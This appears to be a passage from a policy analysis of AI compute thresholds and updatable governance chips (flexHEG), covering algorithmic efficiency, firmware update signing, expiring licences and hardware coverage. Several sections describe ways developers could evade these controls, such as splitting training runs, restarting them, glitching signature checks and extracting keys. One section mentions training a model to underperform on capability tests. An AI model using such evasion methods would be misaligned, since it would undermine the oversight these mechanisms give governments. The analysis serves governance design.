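Suppose a threshold T0 matches the compute needed today for some capability, and that this requirement falls by a factor of g each year. To keep catching the same capability after t years, the threshold has to become

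T(t) = T0 / g^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations and applies the formula for three years. The last column gives the number of H100s that could perform that many operations in about two months at full speed, based on 10,000 of them reaching 10^26 in that time.

| Yearly gain g | Source of the estimate | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 |
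| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 20 | MIRI, catch-up only | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 or 2 |

Leaving the threshold unchanged has the same effect as raising it. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a developer who stays just under 10^26 operations three years from now will get results that would take about 2.7 × 10^27 operations today.

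The November 2026 limit on rented computing weakens in the same way. It allows about 758 H100s, which can perform about 7.6 × 10^24 operations in two months. After three years at g = 3, that many operations would accomplish as much as about 2 × 10^26 operations do today.

The bottom rows of the table are doubtful because the formula assumes that g is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it isn't. They removed well-known improvements from small language models to measure how much each had reduced the compute needed. All the changes they tested, together with published estimates for those they couldn't test, gave a combined reduction of less than 100 times at small scale. The 2024 estimate implies a reduction of 22,000 times over roughly the same decade.

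Much of the gap seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replacing an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023, they recovered a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. That total could easily be wrong because it extrapolates across roughly five orders of magnitude, but the growth of the advantage with size matters more here. If big training runs benefit most from better methods, the compute needed for a small run falls more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their data gave no good reason to think that very small models could match much larger ones.

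So a falling threshold probably wouldn't drop as far as one or two H100s in three years, at least for the kind of capability that now takes 10^26 operations. But even at 1.8 times a year, the slow end of the 2024 interval, it would still have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 in that time.

A chipmaker could in principle build the formula into a fixed limit, with a clock in the chip and a threshold that falls on a schedule. The main objection is that g is uncertain. If the maker chose 3 and the true rate was 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the maker chose 10 and the true rate was 3, the chip would by then block ordinary work, and nobody could correct it. This uncertainty is a better argument for updates than algorithmic progress alone, because a steady, known rate of progress would need only a timetable.

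### Two purposes that pull the number in opposite directions

The formula holds capability constant, but many compute thresholds are meant to catch only the handful of largest training runs, so they have to rise as those runs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 125-fold (5^3) in three years, and a threshold that sat at the frontier at 10^26 would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^28 to stay there.

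After three years, the threshold needed to catch models of a given capability and the one needed to catch only frontier models differ by a factor of 3,375 if g is 3, and 27,000 if g is 6. A threshold that stays at 10^26 operations misses models as capable as those it was meant to catch, and also catches many that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At full speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in a little over nine hours.

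The projected rise is uncertain too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) questions whether past growth in compute will continue. By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace, a frontier threshold would reach about 1.6 × 10^27 after three years, an eighth of the figure above.

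Lawmakers don't always choose between the two purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it directs the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary. The Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend, which points to a lower number, but it also requires amendments to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which points to a higher one. Firmware that can be updated overnight doesn't help if officials haven't decided whether to raise or lower the threshold. States that share control of an updatable rule would have to decide this first or write two thresholds, perhaps a falling one that triggers a safety test and a rising one that triggers inspection of the largest projects.

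### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown answer the argument from algorithmic progress by separating two effects of more efficient methods. The access effect lets people with modest resources reach capabilities that were out of their range. The performance effect lets people with large resources reach capabilities that nobody had before. If methods become three times as efficient, a university that can use 10^24 operations can do what used to take 3 × 10^24, and a company that can use 10^27 can do what used to take 3 × 10^27. The company still has a thousand times as much compute, so it will usually reach each new dangerous capability first.

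In their work on flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie make a version of this reply when they argue for governing only the moving frontier. They add that developers with the most compute can use their stronger models to build countermeasures before older capabilities spread, so a model of any given ability becomes less dangerous over time. They accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of compute outside the scheme.

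If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, large developers benefit more from new methods than small ones do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared improvements in methods added a factor of 7.5. But it also finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the access effect operates. The two studies are hard to reconcile. One likely reason is that Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. Better data, some of it written by stronger models, is an important way for weaker developers to catch up.

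How well the reply works depends on the danger. Some dangers depend on relative strength, such as one state gaining a decisive military advantage over another. For these it makes sense to watch the leaders, and a weaker model becoming cheap changes little. Other dangers arise at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it. In that case, the lead provides time to prepare.

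A rough calculation shows how much time. Suppose that the first run to produce a dangerous capability costs $1 billion and that a small group could raise $1 million. The price has to fall a thousandfold. It falls by g each year through better methods and, on Epoch AI's figures, by another factor of 1.49 as chips become better value. The wait is then

t = ln(1000) / ln(1.49 × g)

This gives about four and a half years at g = 3, two and a half years at g = 10 and two years at g = 20. Two years might be long enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can exploit, but it is a short time to develop vaccines and distribute them worldwide.

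The wait for a capability can also be much shorter, because a group doesn't always have to train its own model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A cap on training runs could still reach the companies that publish these models, since they are large and few, but only if it took effect before they released the weights.

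The threshold for a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall, but it can't fall forever. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute becomes infeasible. Enforcement would get harder well before that. If the threshold falls sixfold each year, it will reach 46 H100s within three years, and a cluster of that size fits in an ordinary office building. Enforcement would then depend on whether the chips in small clusters already had the mechanism, because an update can't add it to chips that lack it.

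### What a count of training operations leaves out

Adjusting the threshold assumes that training compute is still the right thing to count, which is only roughly true even on the day a rule is written. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At a threefold improvement each year, that difference equals nearly four years of progress. Since about 2024, newer ways of building and using models have made training compute a less reliable measure of capability.

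A threshold on training compute misses gains from reasoning at run time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate work before it answers, and it often does better the longer it works. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models take much more compute to use. Epoch AI's index of capability has climbed by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The newer model in the Qwen pair needed so little training compute partly because it relies on reasoning, but it takes more compute to run than the older one because its answers are much longer. The number of training operations is the same whether the finished model spends a second or an hour on a question. To cover this, a rule would have to measure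 how the model is used, which means changing the mechanism as well as the number.

Distillation makes it hard to count the compute behind a model. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance for about 3 percent of its training compute. A regulator could add the larger model's operations to the smaller one's total, but outsiders usually can't tell which models were distilled. Even when they can, the larger model may belong to another company in another country, and the text it produced includes no record of its training. Because of this problem, the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of its estimate. Distillation is less of a problem for rules aimed at frontier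 models, because someone has to train the large model first.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining makes it less clear what counts as training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes mostly the same computation as answering customers, so the designers of a chip that counts training operations would have to decide whether to include it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a written rule can settle the question with a definition. Compliance is harder to check, because developers publish very little about the compute they use at this stage, and Epoch AI finds too little public data even to estimate a trend.

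Training spread over several sites poses a different problem, because the total number of operations is still the right measure but each site has data only on its own share. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG devices could detect and block such training if every chip in the run has one. Updatable chips would then have a clear advantage over a threshold on paper, which depends on somebody adding up the sites' reports.

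### A first filter, or a different trigger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and defend a narrower use of compute thresholds. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and outsiders can verify it more easily than most other properties of a model. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide what restrictions apply.

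A compute threshold that only selects models for testing can tolerate a lot of error. If it selects a harmless model, the result is one unnecessary round of testing, so regulators can set the threshold low and revise it every year or two without much harm. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and regulators will notice such misses only if they also test a sample of models below the threshold. A chip with fixed circuitry could support this kind of selection if it only reported its compute count and a regulator decided which models to test. Only a programmable chip could itself block a run until the developer had passed a test.

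In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that regulators apply rules to companies instead of sorting models by training compute. The rules could cover, for example, companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. More ambitious companies spend more, whether on pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data, so a spending trigger is less sensitive to changes in method. A company that spends little and distils somebody else's model would still escape it.

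Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about domestic law, where a regulator can demand a company's accounts. A chip can't measure spending, so if legislatures follow their advice to regulate by spending, a threshold on the chip would be less useful for domestic regulation. But rival governments are unlikely to share their companies' accounts with each other, and they may find a signed count of operations, despite its faults, easier to check than a budget.

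## What an update can change on a chip already in use

Once officials agree on a new threshold, it still has to reach chips in data centres they may not control. The flexHEG reports propose a procedure for this.

### How a new rule takes effect

Suppose three states have capped training runs at 10^26 operations and now agree to lower the cap to 10^25. Engineers put the new number in a firmware file. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all three states have to sign the file. The manufacturer installed the states' public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly, so the processor can check the signatures without contacting anyone.

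Petrie and Aarne also allow for a vote, in which k of the n parties on a list must approve, and they give a short program to check it. The program computes the file's hash and goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from parties not on the list and any second signature from the same party. It tests the rest against the matching public keys and accepts the file once it has found k valid signatures. For three states that must all agree, k and n are both 3. Because the program checks only who approved the file, it would also accept a badly drafted rule that had enough valid signatures.

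The file can arrive by any route, so data centres that stay off the internet for security can still receive it. Once the processor accepts it, the new cap replaces the old one, and rollback protection stops the owner from restoring the earlier version.

None of this makes the owner install the file, and an owner who would lose by the change has a reason not to. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose giving each firmware version a limited lifetime, counted down by a clock in the device. Their example is three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions, when engineers are still finding bugs. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs a newer version, the device locks down. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a new, separate licence at regular intervals, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with.

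The approvers can't take back a licence or a lifetime they have already granted. The owner controls what reaches the device and could block any stop signal, which is why Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. An owner who renewed the day before the states signed the new cap could keep using the old cap for almost three more months. Shorter lifetimes would reduce that delay, but operators would have to deliver licences more often. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so licences can come in but no data can leak out.

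Locking a device down is a severe penalty for a missed deadline. When its firmware expires, the device could instead fall back on a baseline ruleset, which is permanent and fairly restrictive. The baseline might allow any work on small groups of chips, or allow only models from an approved list. Because no update can revoke the baseline, a mistake in it could last as long as the chip unless the owner cooperates with a repair. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult to include in early devices.

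States may also fail to agree on anything new. Aarne and Petrie would then let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. This keeps the chips running, but after a failed negotiation the old limit stays in force, just as it would on a chip with a fixed limit.

Chips that only report on their use don't need update deadlines, because an attestation includes the firmware version and the other side can tell whether it is current. However, Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay installing an update until its rivals had installed it, and for a while it would be the only one still able to break the new rule.

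### What an update can change

The table sorts possible changes from shallowest to deepest. The last column gives what the hardware must already contain, since an update can't add it.

| What changes | Example | What the hardware needs |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The cap falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations | Storage for the number that an update can overwrite |
| The quantity measured | The rule limits training data, or linked chips, instead of operations | Access to the chip's memory or network traffic |
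| The workloads covered | Reinforcement learning starts to count toward the cap | Records detailed enough to tell kinds of work apart |
| The kind of guarantee | A chip that reported large runs now blocks them | A way to stop the chip, and an enclosure that protects it |
| The approvers | A fourth state joins, or two signatures become enough | A list of keys that an update can replace |

Petrie and Aarne would make shallow changes easier to approve than deep ones. A majority might be able to change a number within a range the states had already agreed on, while replacing the whole firmware would take a larger majority.

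Measuring something new is harder than changing a number, and the difficulty depends on what is being measured. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between counting computation, classifying workloads and verifying details such as which data a developer used. For counting, a chip needs a meter and a key to sign the readings. Classification relies on patterns, such as thousands of chips running steadily at full speed and exchanging data as training requires. To verify details, the device needs access to the work itself.

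O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version of the fixed set. Each chip checks the identity of every chip it connects to and enforces a cap on their number. If a regulator lowers the cap, the chips automatically reduce their connections. The researchers list as an unsolved question whether anyone can change such a cap after manufacture without giving a moderately well-funded attacker an easy way around it.

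An update that changes which workloads are covered can also apply to past workloads. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier from time to time and running it again over stored logs. A developer who disguised a training run last year would then have to worry that any later version might detect it. This works only if the device kept the logs.

Changing a rule from reporting a run to blocking it is mostly simple in software. Petrie and colleagues reason that a device able to prove by itself that a run stayed under a cap can probably also refuse the operation that would take the run over it. Requiring a licence for each large run lies between reporting and blocking, because the chip blocks the run only until an authority signs an approval. Replacing the list of approvers is also simple in software, but it is the most far-reaching change because the new approvers control every later rule.

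### What the silicon fixes

A rule can use only the signals that reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources. The chip's high-bandwidth memory holds the weights and intermediate results, so access to it would support the widest range of rules. The instructions sent to the chip show what work the developer requested, though they prove little unless the chip can be trusted to carry them out. Network traffic shows how chips share a job. Built-in performance counters tally operations and memory use. Power consumption is hard to falsify without physical changes to the machine, but gives only a rough picture of the work. One existing prototype relies on detailed power measurements. An update could improve how such a device interprets these measurements, but could not let it read a model's weights.

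The guarantee processor's speed limits how much it can check. If it were as fast as one of Blackwell's 192 main computing units, it could recompute about one result in 192, so it would almost always miss a single false result. If a developer falsified 1,000 results, the processor would have about a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − (191/192)^1000), provided it picked its samples at random and read the true inputs and outputs. It could therefore enforce rules against sustained cheating, such as a hidden training run, but not rules that depend on catching one isolated computation.

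Encryption also takes computing power. Some rules, including caps on the number of linked chips, work best if the chips encrypt what they send to one another. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, without special circuits for the job, encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would use about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent. They guess that developers would tolerate an overhead of 1 or 2 percent in normal circumstances and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. If they are right, an update could require encrypted links on chips without the circuits, but encrypted memory would probably use too much computing power.

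Memory limits some rules more than others. The list of operation counts that travels with the data takes about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the data itself. A full record of the work is much larger, and Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it grows by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip. If every device in a million-chip cluster kept the whole cluster's record, each would have to store 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write. Later rules that depend on a cluster's full history would have to divide the analysis among the devices or find a compact summary.

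The clock can help enforce the cap on operations as well as update deadlines. A developer who reached the cap could export the unfinished model, load it again as ordinary outside data, and start a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could accept outside data without an explanation only if a dated fingerprint on a public record proves the data is at least three months old. They calculate that, with a cap of 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. An update could add this rule to a chip that has a reliable clock. A simpler device might count processor cycles instead of time, but an owner could exploit this by leaving the chip idle to save up its allowance.

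An update can replace the approvers' public keys, but the device also has its own private key for signing attestations. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false statements in the chip's name, and new firmware doesn't remove the attacker's copy. Petrie and Aarne want a signature method that would withstand quantum computers, since an attacker who could forge the approvers' signatures could install any rule.

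The casing limits the most important change in the table, the switch from reporting to blocking. A casing that only shows signs of tampering is enough for an agreement based on reports, but blocking rules need one that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, and firmware can't add that. States that install the cheaper casing therefore largely commit themselves to a verification-based agreement for the life of those chips.

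### Integrated, retrofitted and firmware-only versions

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding the mechanism to a chip. These methods differ in how quickly they can be deployed and in how many kinds of rule an update could later introduce.

An integrated version puts the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself or on its circuit board. It could have direct access to memory, instructions and counters, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. This version is the most adaptable to rules that nobody has thought of yet, but it needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation, and nobody can add it to existing chips.

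A retrofitted version attaches to finished chips, most promisingly as a replacement network card. The card handles the traffic between servers, so it suits rules about large clusters, but it works less well if the cap on training operations falls. In one of Nvidia's current rack designs, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data through their own fast links, bypassing the network card. Together they are about as fast as 180 H100s and could perform nearly 2 × 10^24 operations in two months at full speed. If the cap fell to 10^24 operations, a whole training run could fit inside one such rack, and the network traffic would reveal little about it.

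The network card would then have to read the chips' memory directly. Nvidia lets outside devices do this, but the data passes through other components, where a skilled owner might falsify it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's system for protecting customers' data also blocked this access. A server's management module would be easier to replace than its network card, and it already receives power readings. But it is off the main data path, so an owner could feed it false readings more easily.

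A firmware-only version adds no hardware and instead reprograms small processors already on the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these on each of its AI chips, and the one that manages the chip reportedly has full access to everything on it, including the memory controllers. A firmware-only version might therefore have access to more signals than a retrofitted network card, and so be more flexible than it first appears.

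The weakness of the firmware-only version is security. An attacker can disturb the chip's power supply while it checks a signature, and on an unprotected chip the check may wrongly succeed. Outsiders also can't easily inspect a proprietary chip to confirm that the firmware works as intended, and only a manufacturer whose signature the chip accepts can issue the update. This version would therefore suit a domestic regulator better than a group of rival states. It is the only one of the three that could bring new rules to chips already sold without anyone adding hardware, if their owners agreed to install it.

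Petrie and Aarne also consider ordinary software on the server's main processor, with secure hardware that signs a record of what ran. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on products like this in 2025. The software would be easy to update, but it could only support reports, because an owner could switch to other software at any time.

### From a compute cap to a safety test

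Suppose the three states decide that a cap is too crude and instead want any run above 10^25 operations to pause after every further 5 × 10^24 operations so the model can be tested for dangerous capabilities. On 10,000 H100s at full speed, a test would come about every three days. If the developer skips a test, or the model scores above a limit, the chips block further training. Petrie and colleagues include this kind of rule among those that flexHEG could enforce.

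To enforce the cap, the device needed only the list of operation counts. That list can also establish when a test is due, but it contains nothing about the model. The new rule requires several other things:

- The device has to identify the weights in training, for example by computing their hash, so that the developer can't submit a weaker model for the test. This requires access to memory.
- It has to record the computations in the test and confirm that they used those weights and the approved questions.
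- It has to store the questions in encrypted form. A developer who could read them might train the model to do badly on purpose.
- It has to be able to stop the whole cluster, which means that the devices must exchange messages that an attacker can't forge.

An update can supply the software for all of this. If the device has no access to memory, or no protected place to keep the questions, the states will have to wait for new chips.

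If a training run is already in progress when the rule arrives, the developer might have trained the model to hide its abilities before any test existed. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG could plausibly verify that this didn't happen, but that doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult. The check would need records of the data and methods from the beginning of the run. If the old firmware kept only operation counts, no update can recreate the missing records.

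The first firmware should therefore record more than the first rule needs. At 10 kilobytes a second, one chip's record comes to about 78 gigabytes in three months, which is easy to store. Petrie and Aarne want the device to hold months of such logs. They suggest keeping the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and opening them only after an incident. Developers may still object, because rivals would want to steal a detailed record of how they train their models.

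### How much time an update saves

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a threshold that was right when officials chose it is g^t times too high after t years. The table uses g = 3 and assumes that a negotiated threshold is right on the day the states sign it and stays in force while they negotiate the next one.

| How the number changes | Longest time before replacement | Factor by which it is too high |
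|---|---|---|
| Never, on a chip used for five years | 60 months | 243 |
| Every three months, with no delay in agreeing | 3 months | 1.3 |
| After 18 months of talks, with three months to install | 21 months | 6.8 |
| After 18 months of talks, installed at once | 18 months | 5.2 |
| After six months of talks, with three months to install | 9 months | 2.3 |

The first two rows, 243 against 1.3, show the case for updates at its strongest. The 243 applies only to the oldest chips, because a manufacturer could put a new fixed limit in each year's products. The 1.3 is more misleading, because it leaves out any time the approvers need to agree.

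Eighteen months of talks is not a pessimistic assumption. BIS answers to only one government, yet it needed about a year to correct its rule on link speed, almost 17 months to close the H20 gap and about three years to deal with rented chips. Even with 18 months of talks, updatable chips do better than chips with a number fixed for five years by a factor of about 35. Most of the remaining error comes from the talks. If every chip installed the update immediately, the error would fall only from a factor of 6.8 to 5.2. If the talks took six months instead of 18, it would fall to 2.3. Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would be useful in an emergency for which states had already agreed on a response, but they would do little for a threshold that diplomats revise every year or two.

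The result is worse if negotiators use old data. If they choose the number at the start of the talks and the next round also takes 18 months, the number will be 39 months old and about 36 times too high by the time the last chip replaces it. Faster progress increases the error from every delay. At g = 10, a 21-month delay makes the number 56 times too high.

States could save time by negotiating a procedure for setting the cap instead of the cap itself. They might agree that a majority can move the cap anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26, and leave the choice to a technical committee. If the committee took three months and installation took another three, the cap would be at most 1.7 times too high. The states would have to bargain hard only once, over the range and the committee's membership.

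Adding a new kind of rule takes longer than changing a number because someone has to write and test the software. Petrie and Aarne estimate four person-years of work for basic automatic checks and ten or more to explore sophisticated ones. If ten engineers needed a year for this work after the talks ended, the old cap would stay in force for 33 months and end up about 20 times too high. Petrie and colleagues say adapting the checks to new technology may be expensive and slow, though they hope AI programming tools will lower the cost.

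### Aims that a chip can't check

Some of the things governments care about most are not properties of a computation. Petrie and colleagues state that malicious intent can't be observed on a chip, and give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip can't allow one use and block the other.

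They also concede that, for many of the safety properties people want in advanced models, nobody can yet write a definition precise enough for a device to check automatically, especially if the developer is trying to cheat. This is one reason they loosened Dalrymple's original concept of a device that enforces every rule by itself.

A chip can fail to detect even a well-defined property if the developer divides the work. In a mixture of experts, several neural networks each handle the inputs they are best at. A developer could train each network as a separate small project, and nothing on any device would show that they belonged to one large system. Petrie and colleagues expect the divided system to perform worse, so they would set limits low enough to account for this workaround, and perhaps require developers to report the purpose of each run.

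There is also a mathematical limit, which is easier to avoid. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can decide from a program's code alone whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne get around this by having the device log each operation as it happens, so that it checks what the program did instead of predicting it, though the log doesn't show what the results were for.

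Because the approvers can't prohibit a dangerous purpose, they would have to use substitutes, such as requiring a test or restricting a powerful model to devices that run it with certain safeguards. A developer willing to defy the agreement openly can keep altering a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. This is riskier for a developer who fears exposure, because a later classifier may detect the disguised workload in old logs. The ability to update is most useful for these substitutes, because the approvers can replace a weak one when researchers find a better one.

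When no automatic check will do, people can examine the records. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could study the records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember, or that an AI agent could read them and report only its conclusion. Inspectors could also combine the records with intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers, which might reveal who was using the results and why. Each step gives up some of the privacy the chip was supposed to protect. These steps would work equally well with records from a chip whose rules nobody could change, as long as it had recorded the right things.

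## Building the hardware before the rules are agreed

An update works only on chips that already contain the mechanism it changes. If states wait until they sign an agreement to start building guarantee processors, most of the world's AI computing will stay outside the agreement for years. Advocates of updatable chips therefore want to start building before the rules are agreed, which means paying for hardware that may never be used.

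### How long the hardware takes

Petrie and Aarne count their 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work on the device. They allow one to four years for adding it to chip designs, a step that is hard to estimate precisely because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. They cite reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes about three years from design to release.

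Engineers first have to develop the guarantee processor and the enclosure, and outsiders have to examine both before rival states will trust them. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that companies would then finish. If the programme ran from 2027 to 2030 and manufacturers waited for the result, the new chips would displace the old ones from frontier work between late 2033 and late 2037. Manufacturers could bring this forward by starting work before the prototype was complete.

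Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030 would include the device. Nobody has announced a chip with an integrated version, so the integrated version could now meet that date only if the shortest estimate, one year, is correct.

Better training methods make it riskier to wait for an agreement before building the hardware. If training efficiency triples every year at every scale, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 58 in 3.7 years and about 5,900 in 7.9 years. States that waited might see the capability they were worried about spread to small clusters before their chips could enforce any limits.

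Retrofits are quicker to deploy than an integrated device, and Petrie and Aarne suggest them for treaties that come at short notice and for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. A retrofit might need only an empty storage-drive slot. Each tray in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has eight, and some operators may not use them all. Firmware changes are faster still. A manufacturer could make existing chips require a new licence from time to time, and a regulator could withhold it until software on the same servers had given auditors evidence that the owner was following the rules. Both routes reduce the harm from starting late, but they are less secure and support fewer kinds of rule than an integrated device.

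Long lead times favour updatable rules only if nobody can yet write the right rules, because a manufacturer can't build a fixed limit until someone has chosen it. Otherwise, they are no reason to prefer updatable rules, since both approaches need new chips.

### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

Suppose that every AI chip sold after a certain date carries the mechanism, and that the total capacity in use grows by a factor of G each year. If the capacity on that date is K, it will be K × G^t after t years. Older chips can supply at most K of that, so the share held by chips with the mechanism is at least

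coverage = 1 − K / (K × G^t) = 1 − G^(−t)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continues, the installed base will grow at about the same rate. The table compares this rate with slower growth, assuming that owners never retire a chip.

| Yearly growth (G) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach 90% |
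|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 87% | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 42% | 60% | 12.6 years |

If total capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, old chips would make up 8 percent of it after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne give that range as the time a generation of chips takes to stop mattering at the frontier. The comparison is rough because they count from the launch of the next generation, when vendors are still selling the old one.

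Starting early helps most when development is quick. If states begin now and reach an agreement in five years, coverage at signing will be 97 percent if the device takes one year to add and 60 percent if it takes four. If they wait until signing to begin, coverage will start at zero and take three to six years to reach 84 percent.

Ammann and Dalrymple write that the data centres built over the next few years will hold most of the future's AI hardware. This is true only if growth slows sharply. If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold up to 2030 would make up about 6 percent of it by 2033, and a state that missed the current boom could catch up fairly soon. If growth fell to 1.2-fold a year in 2030, the same chips would still make up 58 percent in 2033. Petrie and Aarne think a slowdown is possible, since growth at the present rate would start to use a significant fraction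 of the world's electricity production after 2030. The case for hurrying therefore depends partly on a forecast that the boom will end.

Coverage is also measured as a share of the total stock, and the older chips don't disappear as their share falls. Suppose the stock on the starting date equals 10 million H100s. Three years later it is only 6 percent of the total, but it can still carry out 1,000 training runs of 10^26 operations at once. At full speed, each would take about two months in 8-bit arithmetic or nearly four months in 16-bit. With methods improving threefold a year, the same chips would also accomplish 27 times as much as on the starting date. The older chips therefore matter a great deal for rules about a fixed level of danger, though little for rules about who leads the field. The uncovered stock shrinks only when owners retire their chips, and an owner who wants to avoid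 the rules has a reason to keep them. Buyers who see a mandate coming can also stock up.

The formula also assumes that every new chip carries the mechanism. If only a fraction c does, coverage is c × (1 − G^(−t)), which can never exceed c. At c = 0.8 and G = 2.5, coverage reaches 75 percent after three years and then almost stops rising. The mandate itself could lower c. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if American chips carried features they regarded as surveillance. It notes that those suppliers are still far behind in quality and scale, but that China reportedly planned to triple its AI chip output within a year.

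### Early building as an option

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If better information will arrive later, preserving the area has extra value because it leaves both choices open. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait and learn more, so it should build only if the expected return exceeds the cost by enough to make up for losing that chance.

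Both arguments usually favour waiting, but with AI chips, waiting also closes off choices. A chip sold without a guarantee processor can never have an integrated one, so each year of delay adds to the stock of chips that later rules can't fully reach. Building early is also hard to undo, because the money can't be recovered and the capability stays in data centres as long as the chips do.

A small calculation shows what the decision depends on. Its numbers are purely illustrative and come from no published estimate. Building the hardware costs C. An agreement that needs it arrives with probability p. Starting only when the agreement arrives causes a loss D, from the years in which most chips can't follow the rules. If the agreement comes, early and late builders both pay C, but the early builder avoids D. If it never comes, the early builder has wasted C. Building early is better on average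 when

pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + D)

With C = 1 and D = 9, building early is worthwhile if the chance of an agreement is above 10 percent. That threshold is low enough that people who think a treaty unlikely may still want the hardware. But if retrofits or firmware could deliver much of the coverage within a year, D might be 3, and the threshold would rise to 25 percent.

The formula also treats unused hardware as harmless. Some of its opponents think that a government might use its control over updates against a rival or against its own citizens, or that a thief might steal the signing keys. Let H be the extra harm to expect from having the capability early, averaged over the chance that it never happens. The condition becomes

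pD > (1 − p)C + H

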